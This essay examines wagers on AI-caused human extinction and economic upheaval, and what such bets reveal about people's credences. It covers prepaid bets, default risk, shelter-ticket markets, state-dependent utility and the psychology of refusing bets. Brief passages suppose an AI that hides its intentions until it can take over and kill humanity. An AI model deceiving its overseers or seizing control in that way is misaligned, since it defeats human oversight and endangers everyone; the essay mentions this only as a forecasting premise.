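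Zach Stein-Perlman raised this objection in a comment on Grilo's post, estimating that Colbourn could have borrowed €10,000 and repaid about €15,000 four years later. Colbourn replied that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no stable income, and that loans against his cryptocurrency cost about 10%, with no guarantee that the rate would stay below 15%. He also said that his major motivation was to show how serious he was, and that money for PauseAI in 2024 was worth far more to him than twice as much in 2028. His bet is better evidence of sincerity than a token stake would be, since he will owe €20,000 if he is wrong, but he was paying partly for publicity.

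The optimist is the lender, and has to worry about default. Let *q* be the optimist's own probability of extinction and *d* the chance that the pessimist survives but doesn't pay. The optimist should accept if

(1 − *q*)(1 − *d*) ≥ *X*(1 + *r*)^*T* / *Y*.

Grilo did this calculation before he sent the money. Shares had historically returned about 5% a year above inflation, so his €10,000 would grow to about €12,000 if he invested it instead. He therefore needed to expect at least 60% of the €20,000, and he expected 90%. Since he put the risk of extinction at one in ten million a year, almost all of the remaining 10% was the chance that Colbourn wouldn't pay. Similarly, a reader of Caplan's announcement said the biggest uncertainty in the 2017 bet was whether both men or their estates would remember it in 2030 and bother to settle.

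The chance of default also makes the pessimist's acceptance less informative. Suppose someone is offered the 2026 terms and privately sees a 25% chance that they won't repay even if they survive. Their expected cost falls by a quarter, and at a real rate of 2% their break-even probability drops from 46% to 28%, if they don't mind the damage to their reputation. One participant in the forum discussion was wary of such bets, arguing that someone who expects the world to end within four years has little reason to set money aside for repayment. Colbourn answered that he put doom at perhaps 60%, and that people who burn shared resources for short-term gain had created the danger. His answer is reassuring about Colbourn, but a sceptic lending to a stranger has to consider that the borrowers with the most sincere fears may be the least likely to save.

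Colbourn said he was willing to bet up to $250,000 and could sell a rental house to pay if he lost. Before Grilo approached him, he had advertised a similar bet on X for about a year and found one taker, for about $30. Guaranteeing repayment was hard. He preferred to rely on his public reputation but couldn't expect strangers to take his word. He considered offering the house as collateral, but someone who had consulted a lawyer told him a court probably wouldn't enforce the contract. With escrow, both sides would have to trust whoever held the money, and Colbourn would have to tie up funds. A smart contract (a program that holds cryptocurrency and pays it out automatically) would need a deposit much larger than the debt in case the currency fell in value.

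Collateral can defeat the purpose of the bet even if it guarantees payment. If Colbourn has to lock up €20,000 to receive €10,000, he has €10,000 less to spend before a catastrophe than if he had never bet. Colbourn replied that he planned to keep about half his wealth for after the next five years anyway, because he thought he had about an even chance of living that long. Collateral can therefore work for a pessimist who is unsure and has savings, but it makes no sense for one who is nearly certain of catastrophe and wants to spend everything first.

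Grilo and bruce dealt with this problem by making the payments donations. Grilo said that Colbourn's altruistic reason for betting made him more confident of repayment. To let others copy the arrangement, bruce published a legal template, but warned that it didn't guarantee enforcement.

### Shelter tickets and smaller disasters

Hanson's alternative, in *Refuge Markets*, was to auction tickets to places in a shelter years in advance and let people trade them, since the tickets would stay valuable until very close to the end. He imagined a mine supplied with food and power and permanently occupied by forty expert hunter-gatherers, ten technicians and thirty amateurs. A ticket gives its holder one of the amateur places for a fixed period. If a disaster during that period starts to look more likely, the ticket's price rises, and its owner can sell it at a profit while everyone is still alive.

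The price of a place in a shelter also depends on how rich people are and what interest they can earn elsewhere. Hanson's later post *Compare Refuge, Resort* therefore pairs each shelter with an equally spartan resort that offers little protection. He uses the number of resort tickets it takes to buy one shelter ticket as an indicator of disaster.

Suppose a night in the resort is worth $50, and a night in the refuge is worth the same plus an extra $100,000 if disaster strikes. If traders think the chance of disaster that night is 1 in 10,000, a refuge ticket is worth $60, or 1.2 resort tickets. If the chance rises to 1 in 1,000, it is worth $150, or three resort tickets. The $100,000 is a guess at how much people would pay for a place in a bunker during a catastrophe. Nobody knows the real figure, so the ratio of the two prices is better for judging whether the risk has risen than for estimating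 how large it is.

Hanson also suggested tickets that are valid only if a government adopts a certain policy. If refuge tickets trade for fewer resort tickets with the policy than without it, traders expect the policy to make disaster less likely.

The scheme depends on someone honouring the tickets. One reader objected that people in power would confiscate them as soon as war looked likely. Hanson's response to this kind of worry was that useful prices require only a substantial chance that the shelter will honour the tickets. Fox, in *Bets on an Extreme Future*, points out that the tickets matter only if a shelter can withstand the disaster and people have time to reach it. A pandemic might meet those conditions, but the catastrophe Hubinger described, in which AI kills all humans, presumably wouldn't. If no shelter would help, even a well-informed trader who expected that catastrophe would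 pay nothing extra for a ticket.

The post *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* identifies another problem with markets on extinction. People who overestimate the risk slowly lose money, while people who underestimate it lose nothing until the catastrophe, and perhaps not even then. The post suggests betting instead on near misses that people survive and that happen repeatedly, such as conventional wars between nuclear powers or accidents in biological laboratories, so that people who err in either direction would lose money.

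Inferring the risk of extinction from smaller disasters requires a theory of how the two are related. Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, notes that the severity of many kinds of disaster seems to follow a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in severity makes a disaster rarer by a roughly constant factor. If this pattern holds for the most severe disasters, the frequency of small wars can help us estimate the chance of an enormous one.

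Nobody has a comparable record for AI. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel thought smaller AI disasters were far more likely than one that kills over a tenth of humanity, but both likelihoods were estimates. A pessimist who expects an AI to hide its intentions until it can take over might expect very few smaller disasters first, and would be right to refuse to bet on them.

Fox proposes betting on how people will bet later, when they are closer to the event and know more. For example, two people could bet in 2026 on the median probability of extinction that a survey of AI researchers will report in 2030. They could settle this bet in the ordinary way, but they would be forecasting researchers' future beliefs, which may be wrong.

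### Bets that settle while people are alive

People bet much more readily on what AI will do to the economy, and for higher stakes. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if, by the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted US output per person rises within a year to at least 15% above its previous peak. The 4-to-1 odds imply a 20% probability of that happening. The two sides settled the terms on X in two days.

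Ho alone staked $200,000 on the growth bet, while the optimists in the bets with Yudkowsky and Colbourn since 2017 paid a total of about $16,000 upfront. The growth bet also has no escrow and depends entirely on the bettors' honour. This suggests that people can bet large sums without guarantees. But the growth bet needs less trust than a prepaid one, because nobody pays until the result is known and everyone expects to be around then with a reputation to protect.

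Caplan has also staked $5,000 against $1,000 from Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell. According to Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins if, in at least one year by the end of 2044, world output has plausibly reached four times its 2024 level or fallen to half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins. Karnofsky should accept if he thinks the two outcomes have a combined chance of at least 1 in 6. He was undecided about whether the change would be good or bad, so the bet can't show how likely he thinks a catastrophe is. The stakes are void if either man dies first, so he would gain nothing from a collapse that killed him.

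Attempts to arrange such bets can fail too. In February 2026 the writer Freddie deBoer, who thinks claims about AI are wildly exaggerated, offered to bet the blogger Scott Alexander $5,000 that the American economy would still be "normal" three years later. In *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, deBoer complains that believers in AI offer predictions instead of evidence. The post on Manifold, *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?*, lists 17 conditions, and deBoer would lose if any one failed. For example, unemployment must not exceed 18%, and output must stay between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level.

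Alexander declined the three-year deadline. *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* (2026) quotes his reply that his median date for human-level AI was in the early 2030s, that large economic effects might take a few more years, and that he would make the same bet for 2036. That reply fits the timeline he gave, but deBoer saw it as a retreat from an extravagant claim, according to TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), which also reports that the two had not reached an agreement by 18 February. The economist Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, gave deBoer about a 60% chance of winning over three years, but thought many or all of the conditions would fail within six or eight years. Traders on Manifold, who use play money, also put deBoer's chance at 60% in February.

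A comment under Kling's article, apparently by deBoer, describes how hard it was to choose thresholds that a catastrophe unrelated to AI wouldn't cross. Unemployment had reached about 15% a few years earlier for unrelated reasons.

Some bets on AI have produced a clear result. One of the bets Yudkowsky lost in 2016 was that Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo would not beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt staked $5,000 against Marcus's $25,000 that the market would crash by the end of 2026. A crash required at least two of three things: very low annual revenue at OpenAI, very low annual revenue at Anthropic, or a collapse in Nvidia's data-centre sales. In 2026, a commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had already earned too much for Remmelt to win.

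### How rare are bets on extinction?

Yudkowsky and Colbourn are the only named pessimists in these extinction bets. Others may have bet privately, but public bets are at best rare. The shortage is mainly of pessimists. After Grilo published his bet, several forum users offered to take his side on similar terms, some for as much as six figures. Colbourn was not eager to accept. He wanted an opponent who thought the danger was nonsense, because beating a sympathetic one would make a weaker point.

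The terms explain part of the shortage of bets. All three prepaid bets in the table require a credence between 35% and 46% if the pessimist can earn 2% above inflation, and most worried researchers don't claim to be that pessimistic. Hubinger's figure was above 10% within a decade. At 10%, and the same 2% return, someone who received $100 today should promise to repay at most about $135 in ten years, or 3.1% a year above inflation. A sceptic who accepted those terms would be making an unsecured ten-year loan to a stranger, and would come out ahead only if the chance of default was below 10%. Many sceptics would sensibly decline, even if they were certain that the world would survive.

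## What do the odds a person accepts tell us about their beliefs?

The break-even probabilities of 35% to 46% apply to a pessimist for whom money is equally useful now and later, apart from the interest it can earn. Nobody can infer a credence from a bet without some assumption like this, because people's decisions to bet depend both on how likely they think an outcome is and on how much they would value money if it happened. An observer sees only the decision.

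Suppose someone pays a price *x* for a ticket that pays $1 if there is a catastrophe. They gain 1 − *x* if it happens and lose *x* if it doesn't. Let *p* be their credence, and let *u*(doom) and *u*(survival) be the marginal value of money in each case, meaning how much an extra dollar would be worth to them. They are indifferent when the expected gain equals the expected loss:

*p* × *u*(doom) × (1 − *x*) = (1 − *p*) × *u*(survival) × *x*.

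The odds at which they are indifferent are therefore

*x*/(1 − *x*) = [*p* × *u*(doom)] / [(1 − *p*) × *u*(survival)].

If a dollar is worth the same in both cases, the two values cancel and the price equals the credence, as Ramsey and de Finetti wanted. If not, the person has what economists call state-dependent utility, and the price mixes their credence with their need for money. Here is what happens to someone whose credence is 10%:

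| Value of a dollar after the catastrophe, compared with survival | Price at which they are indifferent |
|---|---|
| Three times as much | 25 cents |
| The same | 10 cents |
| Half as much | 5 cents |
| A tenth as much | 1 cent |
| Nothing | 0 cents |

An onlooker has to infer the person's credence from the price they accept. A price of 5 cents fits a credence of 5% if money would keep its value in doom, about 10% if it would lose half its value, and about 34% if it would lose nine tenths. If doom means extinction, *u*(doom) is zero, so the person should pay nothing for the ticket at any credence below certainty.

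### The surgeon's wife

Decision theorists have known about this problem for decades. Robert Aumann raised it in letters to Leonard Savage, whose theory of subjective probability relies on bets. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2025) quotes Savage's reply: "the problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it".

Aumann's example was a man whose wife faces an operation that will either cure her or kill her. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) makes the man a surgeon, so that his wife has a reason to want his honest opinion, and works through several ways he might react to her death. Suppose he gives her an even chance of surviving. If her death would devastate him so much that nothing else mattered, he would bet nothing on it, and a theorist following Savage would conclude that he thinks her death is impossible. If he would carry on but enjoy each dollar half as much, his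 bets would suggest that he gives her a two-thirds chance of living.

He might also become more cautious with money as a widower, which could make his bets contradict each other. For a prize of $9, he would rather bet on her death than on an event that he thinks is only 10% likely and that can happen only if she lives. For a prize of $100, he would rather bet on that event. Baccelli concludes that, whatever a person's circumstances, we can safely infer only that they don't think an event is impossible if the money they would receive in it affects their choices.

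De Finetti hoped to avoid this problem by keeping the stakes small. Kadane and Winkler (1987), in *De Finetti's Methods of Elicitation*, showed that the person's fortune apart from the bet must also be independent of the event. Everybody has other stakes in human extinction. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999), in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, find that such stakes can distort the probabilities inferred from lotteries, promissory notes and scoring rules (payments that depend on a forecast's accuracy), unless each extra dollar is always worth the same to the person.

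An onlooker could try to correct for the distortion in two ways. Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, supplement a person's actual preferences with their preferences under hypothetical probabilities. For example, one could ask a worrier which bets they would take if they knew that the chance of catastrophe was 50%, and compare the answer with the bets they take now. Karni (1999), in *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When Preferences Are State-Dependent*, designed an experiment instead, but according to Tsakas it gets close to the true credence only as the payments grow without limit. Hypothetical questions cost less, but the onlooker has to trust the person's answers, and critics of p(doom) turned to bets to avoid relying on that kind of trust.

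Tsakas's solution is to have people bet on something related to the event. Suppose a woman's husband is paralysed and may recover, and he has a 50% chance of having received an experimental drug in a trial. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she no longer cares whether he had the drug or a placebo, so she can bet on that without distortion. She gives an 80% chance that he had the drug if he recovers and a 40% chance if he doesn't. Those answers fit the known 50% only if she thinks he has a 25% chance of recovering, since 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40% = 50%. The method needs a bet that matters to her in each outcome, so it wouldn't work for extinction, where nobody would be alive to collect on one of the two bets.

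### Spending the money first

A prepaid bet pays the pessimist while everyone is alive, so the value of money after extinction doesn't affect the odds they accept. But those odds depend partly on how much the pessimist values money now compared with money on the repayment date.

Let *R* be the most dollars someone would agree to repay later for each dollar they receive now, if they were certain to survive. They should accept *X* now and a debt of *Y* later if *p*, their probability of not surviving to repay, is at least 1 − *R* × *X*/*Y*. Under Caplan's 2026 terms, the debt is twice the payment, so the break-even probability is 1 − *R*/2, which falls as *R* rises.

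Someone who thinks extinction is impossible would still be close to accepting Caplan's bet if they had a credit card debt that costs 20% a year above inflation. They could use his $250 to pay off part of the debt. That part would otherwise grow to $495 in three and three-quarter years, or $518 in four, and Caplan wants $500 after slightly less than four years.

The other person has a 40% credence in extinction by 2030, a secure job and savings that earn 2% above inflation. They already spend about as much as they want to. Their break-even probability is 46%, so they refuse the bet. The bet is even worse for them than that figure suggests, because if they wanted another $250 to spend before 2030, they could take it from their savings and be $271 poorer in 2030 instead of $500 poorer. While their savings last, that is cheaper than betting whether their credence is 40% or 90%. An onlooker who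 took interest in the bet as a sign of fear would wrongly judge this person to be the less afraid of the two.

Expectations about AI can also change *R*. Economists often assume that each doubling of a person's spending adds the same amount to their wellbeing, so an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich. Someone who is sure that AI will triple their income by 2030 should take the money even if they see no danger, because repaying it will reduce their wellbeing by less than receiving it adds. Someone who expects AI to halve their income if they survive should refuse unless their credence in extinction is at least 75%. The table's figures for these two people exclude interest.

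| Person offered Caplan's terms | Credence | *R* | Break-even | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has card debt at 20% | 0% | About 2 | About 0% | Nearly indifferent |
| Contented saver | 40% | 1.08 | 46% | Refuses |
| Expects AI to triple their income | 0% | 3 | Below 0% | Accepts |
| Expects AI to halve their income | 70% | 0.5 | 75% | Refuses |

In general, small gambles reveal probabilities distorted by the marginal value of money (Nau 1995, *Coherent decision analysis with inseparable probabilities and utilities*).

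### Would a sincere pessimist borrow?

Caplan draws a stronger conclusion from behaviour outside the bet. He says he has never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years, and that they obviously would be if they took their view seriously. *How can I bet on short timelines?* partly agrees, saying that money is valuable to its writer only before the point of no return, so a low-interest loan is better than any bet, even one that pays up front. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish similarly argue that existential risk from AI would raise real interest rates under every mainstream economic model, because people who expect a shorter future have less reason to save.

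Suppose a person would borrow at up to 2% above inflation if they were certain to survive, but a bank charges 6% above inflation. A five-year loan is worthwhile to them only if their credence in extinction before the repayment date is at least 1 − (1.02/1.06)^5, or about 17%. For a ten-year loan, the threshold is about 32%. If Hubinger's credence is close to 10%, he has no reason to take either loan, and his failure to borrow would be no evidence against his sincerity.

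Even without interest, moving spending forward brings little benefit, because the original plan already provides most of the enjoyment that money can buy. Suppose someone has $5 million in savings and future earnings, plans to spend $100,000 a year for 50 years, and then learns that there is a 10% chance the world will end in five years. If each doubling of spending is worth the same to them, their best plan is to spend about $110,000 a year for five years and $99,000 a year after that. The change is worth about as much to them as an extra $53 a year. If the chance is 50%, their best plan is to spend about $182,000 a year at first and $91,000 later, which is worth about as much as an extra $3,100 a year.

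The amount they can borrow is also limited. Banks lend to people who can repay, and someone who spends the loan and their savings because they expect the world to end will probably go bankrupt if it survives. Setting aside enough to repay, like putting up collateral, would defeat the purpose of borrowing to spend more before the end. They can still borrow against wages they expect to earn later, but "massively" is hard to defend.

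Another reply draws on card games, where a losing player "plays to their outs" by assuming that the next card will be one that could still save them. A commenter on *You can't really bet on doom* applies this to savings. Given a 95% chance that the universe would disappear overnight, the commenter would plan for the other 5%, in which people will want their pensions, while campaigning to raise that 5% to 6%.

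Planning only for the outcomes in which they survive, or "playing to their outs", makes sense only for money that people would not have spent before the end. Suppose the Earth has a 50% chance of exploding tomorrow, and someone can receive $100,000 today if they promise to pay $150,000 the day after tomorrow. If they count the $100,000 as a benefit whether or not they survive, they expect to gain $25,000. If they count only the money they will have if they survive, they expect to lose $25,000. The second calculation fits better here because they can hardly spend $100,000 well in one evening. Over ten years they could enjoy a great deal of extra spending, so a pessimist who turns down every holiday to save for retirement can't defend that decision by saying they are planning only for survival.

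Caplan's argument therefore has some force against someone who says they are 90% sure the world will end by 2030 but has good credit, a full pension and no interest in borrowing. That person should at least be able to explain their finances. The argument has very little force against people who put the chance at 10%, who are far more common.

### Betting on protective policies

Simon Lermen, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2026 that neither side has a coherent reason to take a prepaid bet. If the pessimist is right, they will have had only a short and mostly useless period to spend the money. Lermen also raised the familiar problem that a pessimist may not save for repayment, and gains little from the bet if they do save. The objection is too strong for someone like Colbourn, whose campaign could use the money immediately, but it applies to people who want the money for themselves.

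Lermen proposed that worriers bet instead on policies that would make survival more likely, such as a US moratorium on data centres before 2030. If the policy passed, they would be more likely to live to spend their winnings. They could also bet with anyone who had an ordinary opinion about the politics, without having to find an opponent who disagreed with them about extinction.

To see what this bet would measure, suppose a worrier gives the moratorium a 20% chance of passing. They expect a 90% chance of surviving to enjoy the money if it passes and a 50% chance if it fails. They value money equally in both cases if they are alive, and would otherwise keep the stake until 2030. The most they should pay for a $1 ticket on the moratorium is

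(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 31 cents.

Suppose someone worried about AI pays 31 cents for a bet that returns $1 if an AI moratorium passes. A sceptic who thinks the moratorium is equally likely to pass would pay at most 20 cents. The extra 11 cents comes from the worrier's fear of AI, but an onlooker who sees only the price can't tell, because a sceptic who thought the moratorium had a 31% chance of passing would also pay 31 cents.

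An onlooker who knew the worrier's political forecast could learn from the price only how much the worrier thinks a moratorium helps. Given that forecast, the price depends on the ratio between the chances of survival with and without a moratorium, which is 1.8 in this example. Someone with the same political forecast who put those chances at 18% and 10% would also pay 31 cents, despite being far more pessimistic. Someone who thought humanity was doomed with or without a moratorium would pay only 20 cents, like the sceptic.

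The value of money among survivors may also vary unpredictably. If a moratorium gives researchers time to make AI safe, and safe AI makes everyone rich, the winnings may be worth very little. A worrier who wants to spend the winnings on campaigning would find them most useful while the political outcome was still in doubt. People who replied to Lermen also pointed out that betting on the moratorium ties up money the worrier could have used to campaign for it, and that if the moratorium fails, the stake goes to whoever took the other side.

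### Refusing both sides

So far each bettor has had an exact credence, but many people don't have one. A researcher might think that the chance of a catastrophe is somewhere between 1% and 20% and have no basis for choosing a number within that range. If they accept only bets that look good at every probability in the range, they will buy a ticket that pays $1 in a catastrophe for less than 1 cent, sell one for more than 20 cents, and refuse to trade at any price in between. This holds even if the winner would survive the catastrophe and be able to collect.

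De Finetti's method rules out such refusals by making the person name a single price. A journalist who asks for one number does much the same. The researcher could honestly answer 10%, then turn down both sides of a bet at 9 to 1. If insiders use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, as Axios suggested, they should behave this way. But someone who says 10% and won't sell a ticket for 60 cents either has a range that extends far above 10% or has some other reason not to bet.

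Other people have an exact credence, but the offer of a bet can change it. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will cause explosive economic growth by some date. An employee of an AI company, who has seen models that the public hasn't, offers the sceptic 10 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the growth happens by then. At a credence of 5%, the sceptic would expect to make 5 cents by selling. But if employees are three times as likely to make such offers when the growth is coming as when it isn't, the offer should raise the sceptic's credence to about 14%, and the sceptic should refuse. The sceptic was sincere about the 5%, and may go back to it after learning that the employee had no special information.

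Worriers can also be suspicious of the person they would bet against. Caplan is known for winning his bets, so a worrier has some reason to reconsider if Caplan is eager to bet. Someone who often wins bets may conclude that people who turn him down don't believe what they say, when some of them decline because they think he is good at betting.

### What the terms can establish

An onlooker who knows enough about a bettor can still put limits on the bettor's credence. Suppose a pessimist accepts Caplan's terms after using up every cheaper source of credit. The onlooker knows that this person never borrowed at more than 8% above inflation before they began to worry about AI, expects no windfall, fully intends to repay and has no other motive for betting. If they were certain to survive, they would agree to repay at most $340 after four years for $250 now. Since they agreed to repay $500, they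 must think there is at most a 68% chance (340/500) that they will have to. Their credence in extinction by 2030 is therefore at least 32%.

If any of those conditions fails, the pessimist's credence could be lower. Publicity alone might be worth the extra $160 to them, though few people would pay an extra $160,000 for it on a stake of $250,000. An onlooker can't calculate the limit without knowing the pessimist's borrowing costs.

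It is harder to infer a person's beliefs from a bet they refuse than from one they accept. They may refuse because they think the risk is low, don't need the money, have only a vague opinion or distrust the other side. The deadline can also be the reason. A person who is certain that AI will kill everyone in 2032 should refuse a bet that ends in 2030, because they would still be alive then and have to pay.

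Caplan's acceptance is easier to interpret, because he will collect only if he is alive to use the money, but it reveals little about how safe he thinks the world is. His $250 would otherwise have grown to about $271 at 2% real interest, so lending it for a promise of $500 makes sense for anyone at least 54% sure of being repaid. Caplan scoffs at the idea that AI will cause human extinction, but his bet shows only that he puts the chance below about 46%. To show that he puts it below 1%, he would have to lend $250 for a promise of about $273 to a borrower who was certain to repay if humanity survived.

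## Why do people avoid betting on catastrophe, or even naming a number?

A worrier who puts the chance of extinction by 2030 at 60% and can't borrow more cheaply elsewhere should expect to profit from Caplan's 2026 terms, but might still turn them down. Psychologists and economists have found several reasons why people refuse bets that look profitable. The experiments described here involved football fans, voters, hospital budgets and urns full of coloured balls. None involved AI risk, so applying their results to extinction takes some guesswork.

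### Betting on what one dreads

Someone who fears their side will lose can soften the defeat by betting on it, since they then win money if it happens. Psychologists call this emotional hedging, and Carey Morewedge, Simone Tang and Richard Larrick found in *Betting Your Favorite to Win* (2016) that people are surprisingly unwilling to do it.

Morewedge describes one of their tests in *Why You Should Bet Against Your Candidate*, in The New York Times. A week before the 2000 US presidential election, the researchers asked more than 100 business students at the University of Chicago who would win, then tailored a bet to each answer. A student who gave Al Gore a 75% chance could choose between $10 if Gore won and $30 if George W. Bush won. By the student's own estimate, each option was worth $7.50 on average, so confidence in Gore was no reason to prefer the bet on him. A Gore supporter who wanted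 some protection against disappointment should have bet on Bush.

Most participants bet on their own side in six studies of elections, professional sports and college sports, according to The Journalist's Resource's *Most people won't bet against favorite candidates, teams*. In two of the studies, more than 45% of college sports fans turned down a real $5 bet against their team, even though they would have risked none of their own money.

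The researchers found no sign that these people feared a jinx or objected to profiting from suffering. Fans were willing to bet on the misery of a rival team's supporters. They also accepted hedges that had nothing to do with their loyalties, and became more willing to bet against their own side as the reward grew. Morewedge and his colleagues conclude that people refuse because they would see taking the money as unwelcome evidence that they are less loyal than they thought.

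Caplan is betting on the outcome nearly everyone wants, so a worrier who takes his money is betting against humanity. If people feel loyal to humanity as fans do to a team, optimists willing to bet should be easier to find than pessimists. Consistent with this, several forum users offered to take Grilo's optimistic side of his bet, and hardly anyone has taken Colbourn's pessimistic side. But the terms of the bets would produce the same shortage of pessimists even without such loyalty, so this is weak evidence that loyalty matters.

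Loyalty also seems to affect betting less than one might expect from the fans who refused free money. In *The Price of Identity* (2023), Donkor, Götte and colleagues separated loyalty from wishful thinking. They gave about 800 people in Kenya and 1,600 in the United Kingdom a budget for betting on English Premier League matches, and collected nearly 40,000 bets, according to *What soccer fans can teach us about the rationale*, an article from SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute. Fans put 20% more money on their favourite teams than on neutral ones. Between 30% and 44% of that gap came from overrating the team's chances, and the rest came from an aversion to betting against it. The aversion was equivalent to valuing winnings from the team's defeat 17% to 27% less than other winnings.

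Suppose a worrier discounts winnings from a survivable catastrophe in the same way. If their credence is 10%, a $1 ticket on the catastrophe would be worth between 7.3 and 8.3 cents to them instead of 10, so anyone inferring their credence from the price would slightly underestimate it. A discount of that size can't explain why somebody would refuse a bet they think is very favourable, although it is an average, and a minority could still refuse at any price.

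Betting on a bad outcome may feel more disloyal when it would harm people one loves. *Disloyalty aversion* (Tang, Morewedge and colleagues, 2017) found across seven studies that participants were more reluctant to bet on the failure of someone close to them than on their own, even in private and even when failure was the likeliest result and paid more. They were as willing to bet on a stranger's failure as on their own. Extinction would kill both loved ones and strangers, and nobody has tested which of them people think about more when they consider betting on it.

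People may be wrong about how bad it would feel to bet against their own side. Kossuth, Powdthavee and colleagues (2020), in *Does it pay to bet on your favourite to win?*, followed 94 England supporters through six matches of the 2018 football World Cup. Before each match they gave some participants £3 to bet as they liked or keep, and assigned others a side at random. Participants who could choose backed England 52.6% of the time and the opponent 17.2% of the time, and mostly kept the £3 otherwise. When England lost, those who had chosen to back it became less happy than those who had kept the money, by 0.4 to 0.9 points on a seven-point scale, but those who had chosen the opponent became no less happy than those who had kept the money. When England won, backing it did not make participants significantly happier.

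This small, exploratory study suggests that fans would do better to hedge, but the advice doesn't carry over to extinction. A fan who hedges collects after the defeat, when the money can cheer them up, whereas no bet can console anyone after extinction. With a prepaid bet, the worrier would have to feel disloyal now in return for money that does nothing about the outcome they dread.

### Putting a price on lives

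Many people also find it offensive to mix money with things they hold sacred. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a community treats as too important to trade off against ordinary goods. It calls exchanging one for money a taboo trade-off.

In one experiment, 228 people each read one of eight versions of a story about Robert, a hospital director. In half of the versions, he had to choose between spending $1 million on a liver transplant for Johnny, a five-year-old boy, and spending it on equipment and salaries. He decided either quickly or after long thought. Participants judged him on several seven-point scales, which the researchers combined into a measure of outrage. Robert provoked the least outrage (1.5) when he quickly chose to save Johnny, and the most (5.7) when he thought for a long time and chose the hospital's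 other needs. When he thought for a long time and then saved Johnny, the score was about 3.4, so people objected to his deliberating even when he chose to save the boy.

In the other half of the versions, Robert had to choose which of two dying boys would get the only available liver. This is a tragic trade-off, meaning one between two sacred values, and people thought better of him when he took longer to decide.

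A prepaid bet on extinction looks like a taboo trade-off because two people haggle over how many dollars one will owe the other if humanity survives. Economists would regard working out the odds carefully as taking the question seriously, but it may make the bettors look worse. Someone who expects this reaction has good reason to decline quickly, without discussing terms.

Not everyone reacts this way. In another experiment, Tetlock and his colleagues asked students from campus political groups about buying and selling votes, organs and adoption rights. Conservatives, liberals and socialists were outraged, while libertarians were barely annoyed. The sample included only 12 libertarians, so this result needs caution. But several of the economists who press worriers to bet are libertarians, including Caplan, and they may underestimate how distasteful their challenge sounds to other people.

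The same team also studied what they call forbidden base rates, statistics that people refuse to use on moral grounds. In one experiment, 330 participants set fire-insurance prices for a homeowner in a high-risk part of a city. Some of them then learned that most residents of the high-risk areas were Black. Racial liberals cut their prices by $190 on average, and everyone else by $22. In a related experiment, liberals didn't dispute the accuracy of such statistics but said the company shouldn't use them even if they were true. These results show that people can reject the use of a probability without thinking it is inaccurate. They are at most an analogy for extinction risk, since the statistics concerned race and there are no statistics on human extinction.

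How much a taboo trade-off outrages people depends on how it is presented. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often go along with such trade-offs once someone redescribes them as routine or tragic. Grilo gave his money to a campaign against AI and wanted his winnings for animal welfare, so each man could see the bet as a trade-off between two good causes. That may have made the bet easier to accept, though neither man gave it as a reason.

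### Unknown odds and unfamiliar subjects

People also dislike betting when they don't know the odds. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) gives the best-known example, in which an urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Someone draws one ball, and the possible bets pay as follows.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest) |
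|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| B | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| C | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| D | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people prefer A to B, and also prefer D to C. No set of probabilities fits both choices. Preferring A to B implies believing that red is more likely than black. C and D both pay if the ball is yellow, so preferring D to C implies believing that black is more likely than red. A and D are the bets with a known chance of winning, one third and two thirds respectively. Ellsberg argued that this behaviour is deliberate and orderly, and that nobody can infer meaningful probabilities from it.

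Someone who dislikes unknown odds may refuse both sides of a bet on AI, as may a researcher who can only put the risk somewhere between 1% and 20%. Critics usually offer only one side, so it is hard to infer a person's credence from their refusal.

People happily bet on elections and football, where nobody knows the odds, so unknown odds can't be the whole explanation. Heath and Tversky (1991), in *Preference and Belief*, asked people to choose between betting on their own judgement and betting on a game of chance that they considered equally likely to pay. People preferred their own judgement when they felt knowledgeable about the subject, and even paid a premium to bet on it. When they didn't feel knowledgeable, the preference disappeared. Moore (2010) and his co-authors later ran three experiments to separate people's dislike of unknown odds from their preference for betting where they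 feel competent, and found strong evidence for both.

AI researchers may not feel competent to bet on extinction. They know a lot about AI, but a misbehaving system might cause extinction through biology, power grids or war. Talking Points Memo, a political news site, endorses a complaint by the AI critic Gary Marcus that most insiders who fear extinction know very little about the fields in which they imagine it starting. If those insiders privately agree, the competence effect would make them reluctant to bet on extinction and much more willing to bet on how capable AI will become. The bets on record fit that pattern, but bets on capabilities are also far easier to settle.

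People's aversion to unknown odds may depend on who is offering the bet. Fox and Tversky (1995), in *Ambiguity aversion and comparative ignorance*, found that people avoided unknown odds when they could compare them with clearer ones, but that the aversion seemed to disappear when they considered the uncertain bet on its own. They propose that people feel the same aversion when they compare themselves with someone better informed. If so, a sceptic facing an AI company employee, or a worrier facing Caplan, may decline to bet out of discomfort as well as rational caution.

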